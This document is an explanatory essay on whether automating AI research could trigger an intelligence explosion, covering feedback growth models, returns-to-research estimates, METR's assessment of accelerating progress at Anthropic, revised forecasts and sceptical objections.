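The ideas feedback loop could restart inside AI companies long before it shows up in GDP. AI research is mostly digital work, and a company can use a better model to develop the next one almost immediately, whereas adding more AI workers across the economy first requires building chip plants and power stations. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better software alone could therefore cause an "intelligence explosion", in which AI compresses years of its own progress into months or less.

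AI research and development is already partly automated. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Whether this makes progress accelerate depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

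### The condition for acceleration

Let $S$ be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let $R$ be research effort. A common model is

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = cR^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}$$

As in the economy-wide ideas equation, $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work. The exponent $\beta$ stands for $1 - \phi$, so the larger $\beta$ is, the more quickly improvements get harder to find.

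Now suppose AI does all the research. Doubling $S$ doubles the amount of AI labour that the same chips can run, so $R$ is proportional to $S$ and the growth rate is proportional to $S^{\lambda - \beta}$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, growth accelerates and is hyperbolic, with $\varepsilon = \lambda - \beta$.

With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling of software takes about 7% less time than the one before (a factor of $2^{-0.1}$, or 0.933). If the first takes 4 months, all the doublings together, including the first, take $4/(1 - 0.933)$, or about 60 months. If the two exponents are swapped, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. After 60 months, a doubling takes more than 8 months and software has improved about 1,500-fold, compared with about 33,000-fold at a constant 4 months per doubling.

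Even in the accelerating version, growth speeds up slowly at first. The growth rate is 25% higher than its original level after one year, double after two and a half years, and ten times as high only after four and a half years.

The condition is stricter while people still do part of the research. Suppose AI's share of research effort is $a$, so that $R = S^a L^{1-a}$, with $L$ for human effort, which grows at rate $n$. Growth then accelerates without limit only if $a\lambda > \beta$. With the same exponents, $a$ must exceed 83%. Below that, growth eventually settles at

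$$g^* = \frac{\lambda(1-a)n}{\beta - a\lambda}$$

| AI's share of research effort | Long-run growth rate, relative to no automation |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.07 |
| 50% | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 5 |
| more than 83% | no limit |

In this model, automating the first half of research has little effect, but automating the next third has a very large one. The table also shows that feedback can double the pace of progress without ever becoming explosive. However, the numbers are sensitive to the exponents, and growth close to the threshold would take many years to settle at a steady rate.

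### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists combine the two exponents into $r = \lambda/\beta$, the returns to research effort. An extra 1% of effort eventually makes software about $r$% better than it would otherwise be. With full automation, growth accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates by Parker Whitfill and Anson Ho, a co-author of the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their central estimates for three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold, though Chan and colleagues describe the uncertainty as substantial and the data as limited. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which leaves open whether growth would accelerate.

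Chan and colleagues calculate that if $r$ stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The worked example has an $r$ of 1.2 but takes three times as long, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between the exponents, while their ratio determines whether growth accelerates at all. If $\lambda$ is raised from 0.6 to 0.8, $r$ rises to 1.6 and the tenfold increase takes about 19 months.

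All these estimates come from a period when people did the research. They provide little evidence about whether returns will stay as high when software is thousands of times more efficient than it is now.

### Linked fields of research

AI research depends on other fields besides software, and progress in one can help another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors at once. In the model, improvements in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

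Feedback loops that are too weak to pass this test alone can pass it together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software eventually leads to another 0.7% improvement in software, and the same is true of chips. Each loop alone dies out, because the 1% gain is followed by gains of 0.7% and then 0.49%, and the total levels off at about 3.3%. But if each 1% improvement in one also leads to a 0.4% improvement in the other, a 1% gain in both leads to a 1.1% gain in both, then 1.21%, and growth accelerates.

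In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, together with just 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change the result as long as automation advances fast enough.

The early effects could be easy to miss. In the example with software and chips, the gain from each round of feedback is only 10% larger than the last, so it takes about seven rounds to double. Rounds that involve chips may also take years, because someone has to build the factories. On any hyperbola that reaches infinity after six years, the growth rate takes the first three years to double.

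### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR looked for this kind of feedback inside Anthropic. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

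The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI. METR compared the AECI's growth from March 2024 to October 2025 with its growth since then.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

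A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one year. METR offers two explanations for why the figure across all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

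Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR described the omitted material in general terms, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Its word deserves some weight because it had the right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted evidence, and did so. But the published scores are much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that AI caused the speedup.

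Anthropic's safety policy counts AI progress as dramatically accelerated when the overall pace is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while the company says it may do so imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

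### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. Doubling the rate of progress without faster compute growth would require algorithms to improve three times as fast as before if they used to provide half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to provide two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's figures.

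Developing better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two contribute equally, quadrupling labour with compute fixed only doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. Making it 2 to 3 times faster therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, doubling the speed of progress uses up the easy ideas twice as fast. Research effort then has to grow faster than before just to maintain the new pace, but the number of human researchers doesn't grow any faster. Cotra estimates a speed-up of about 10 after several months of this, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

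The agreement is striking but not very strong evidence, because the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour accounted for only a third of algorithmic research, the same reasoning would require a speed-up of 8 to 27 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. People may also overstate their own productivity.

Kwa (2026) estimated the speed-up from coding agents using the amount of code merged at Anthropic. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Assuming each line is worth as much as before, several economic models all imply a speed-up of more than 2. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it. In Cotra's model, a speed-up just above 2 would be too small to double overall progress. A speed-up of 10 is compatible with Kwa's lower bound, but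 the amount of code alone doesn't establish it.

### A kink or continuing acceleration at Anthropic

METR's main estimate compares the slopes of two straight lines, so it describes a single change in pace. If the pace had risen evenly since October 2025 and averaged 1.9 times its old level, it would now be about 2.8 times that level, close to the top of the range METR considers plausible. The public data are consistent with such a steady rise but don't require one.

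There is a serious possibility that AI progress sped up in a single late step. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's assessment came out, the forum user nostalgebraist argues that the speed-up of 2024 was a speed-up at OpenAI. Its models' ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models, and it dominated the frontier at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their rate of increase roughly doubled in late 2025 and looks constant before and after. So each company may have sped up once, perhaps because they scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning at different times, rather than the frontier as a whole speeding up twice.

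This would help to explain the figure of 1.4 for all developers, since their earlier pace already included OpenAI's faster progress. It fits less well with METR's view that AI now causes most of the acceleration, but METR's reasons for that view are redacted.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), by another forum user, redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by a steeper line. The new slope is 1.63 to 1.69 times the old one, depending on when the new line begins. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. If the lines kept getting steeper, time horizons would be growing super-exponentially. The same comment lists more ordinary explanations, including noise and hiring. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring.

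Mowshowitz agrees that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. He thinks the scores of unreleased models, which METR included, rule this out. These scores do make a jump with no change in slope unlikely, but a jump with one change in slope would still be a kink.

OpenAI's data raise the same problem with a different measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 predict code from the company's own codebase. The scores are for models after pretraining, when they learn to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. The average error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

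In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a simpler explanation than feedback for a change that large. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model from around March 2026 combined two years of delayed research. A company that fixes such a problem can catch up very quickly, using ideas that people had found at the normal rate. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks other explanations should be accepted only if they are better.

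The measurements therefore show a kink at Anthropic, with some hints of further acceleration. The argument that acceleration will continue depends on AI providing most of the speed-up, in which case better AI should provide more. Measurements should distinguish a single kink from continued acceleration fairly soon. After a single kink, progress in late 2027 would still be about twice as fast as before, while if the pace doubles every year, it would be about four times as fast. That difference should be visible even with error bars as wide as METR's.

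### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

The AI Futures Project treated METR's assessment as a major surprise. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days later, estimated that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7 (four fifths of a 90% increase is 72%). Progress reached that multiplier five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before the update, the group's forecasting model had put the chance of a multiplier that high by November 2026 below 4%, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member.

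The group mainly forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

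| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up in software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Levels of automation reported by Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple feedback model | some time in 2027 |
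| The group's own model, restricted to runs that match 1.7 | February 2027 |

The four simple extrapolations at the top agree to within about a year. Several of them leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates don't depend on continued acceleration. But the methods are far from independent, because they rely heavily on data from one company over the same short period. The date from Davidson's model is conditional on a software explosion, so it isn't evidence that one will happen.

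The date in the bottom row comes from only the simulated histories that match the 1.7. Few did, so the date depends on the more extreme settings of a model that had just failed a test. Also requiring that AI's effect was only 1.2 in May 2026 makes the date later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no strong conclusion.

These conclusions also depend heavily on METR's central estimate. If the true pace were 1.3 times the old one, and AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, AI's multiplier would be only 1.24. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz, and it would hardly justify moving a forecast by more than a year. A revision of this size makes sense if one trusts METR's private evidence, but less sense if one relies only on the published scores.

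### Compute for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute count equally, as in Cotra's calculation, and only labour grows, the returns to extra effort are half as large. If Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2–1.9 describes what happens when both inputs grow together, it falls to 0.6–0.95 when only labour grows, and growth slows even after full automation.

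However, better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Genewein and colleagues note that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more chips. If useful experiments stay the same size, a company can run more of them as its software improves, and the full returns apply. If experiments must grow as fast as the largest training runs, the company can't run more of them. In that case, better software alone can't cause an explosion, according to the limited data that Chan and colleagues cite.

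Whether AI-driven research will make AI progress accelerate is unsettled. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and AI may help them do it better.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the limit is real. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July, and that code per contributor also rose steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should have produced a similar acceleration. Researchers may simply be choosing their experiments more carefully, but if more AI labour produced many more tested ideas, we would expect the number of experiments to rise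 too.

### Slow training runs

Training a leading model can take three months or more, so it may be months before one improvement can help produce the next. Companies can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after pretraining, or by finding methods that need less training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these approaches can reduce the delay.

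A fixed delay before new software contributes to research would keep software from becoming infinite at a finite date, but progress could still accelerate. If research effort depends on the software of three months ago, it is always finite, and so is the software it produces. Each generation can still bring a larger improvement than the one before. With four generations a year, a modest increase in the gain per generation would be enough for extremely fast progress.

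### Thorstad's objections

Genewein and colleagues note that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, citing the philosopher David Thorstad. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence, which he says its defenders have not supplied. He expects ideas to become harder to find, individual bottlenecks to hold back the whole process, and physical resources to limit growth. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the inputs that produce it, since exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains, as in chess.

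A problem with the last of these objections is that it depends on the choice of units. A steady gain in chess rating, for example, is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. The feedback model depends only on how much research a better system can do, which $r$ is meant to measure.

Thorstad's emphasis on sustained growth is harder to answer, because the feedback may have to last a long time before it matters. If $\lambda - \beta = 0.1$, software must become ten billion times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast. If the difference is 0.3, it must become about 2,150 times as efficient. Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms have become 3 to 6 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a 2,150-fold improvement would take four to seven years and a ten-billion-fold improvement 13 to 21. So $r$ has to stay above 1 through a few more years' worth of discoveries if the difference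 is 0.3, and through much more progress than the whole era of large language models has seen if it is 0.1.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explosion. Thorstad argues against a process that keeps accelerating far beyond human level, while the argument by Chan and colleagues requires only that progress accelerate enough to compress years into months, even if it then plateaus. One of their co-authors is Samuel Hammond, the economist who doubts that explosive growth could last. His doubt is compatible with their argument if the feedback is powerful but brief.

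### Tasks with checkable answers

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR says the link between these tasks and broader real-world abilities is uncertain. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about the 2024 speed-up. Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing their ceilings, which makes the recent slope harder to measure.

The usual reply is that AI research is unusually easy to check. An AI agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the model improved, whereas biologists often have to wait for slow and noisy results. A company could therefore automate much of its research while its models remained poor at other work. OpenAI's pretraining data provide some support for a speed-up outside reinforcement learning, the stage that depends most on checkable answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which adds Anthropic's own curve, stresses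 that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. But OpenAI measured the loss on code, and the catch-up that gw describes could explain the apparent speed-up.

Research also includes work that can't be tested quickly, such as choosing which expensive experiment to run or deciding whether a surprising result matters. METR's own judgment tasks suggest that models are only now approaching a useful level at designing evaluations. How much this kind of work slows progress depends on how much of research it makes up. With the exponents used above, progress would not explode if people still supplied a fifth of the research effort, but it could eventually settle at five times its old pace.
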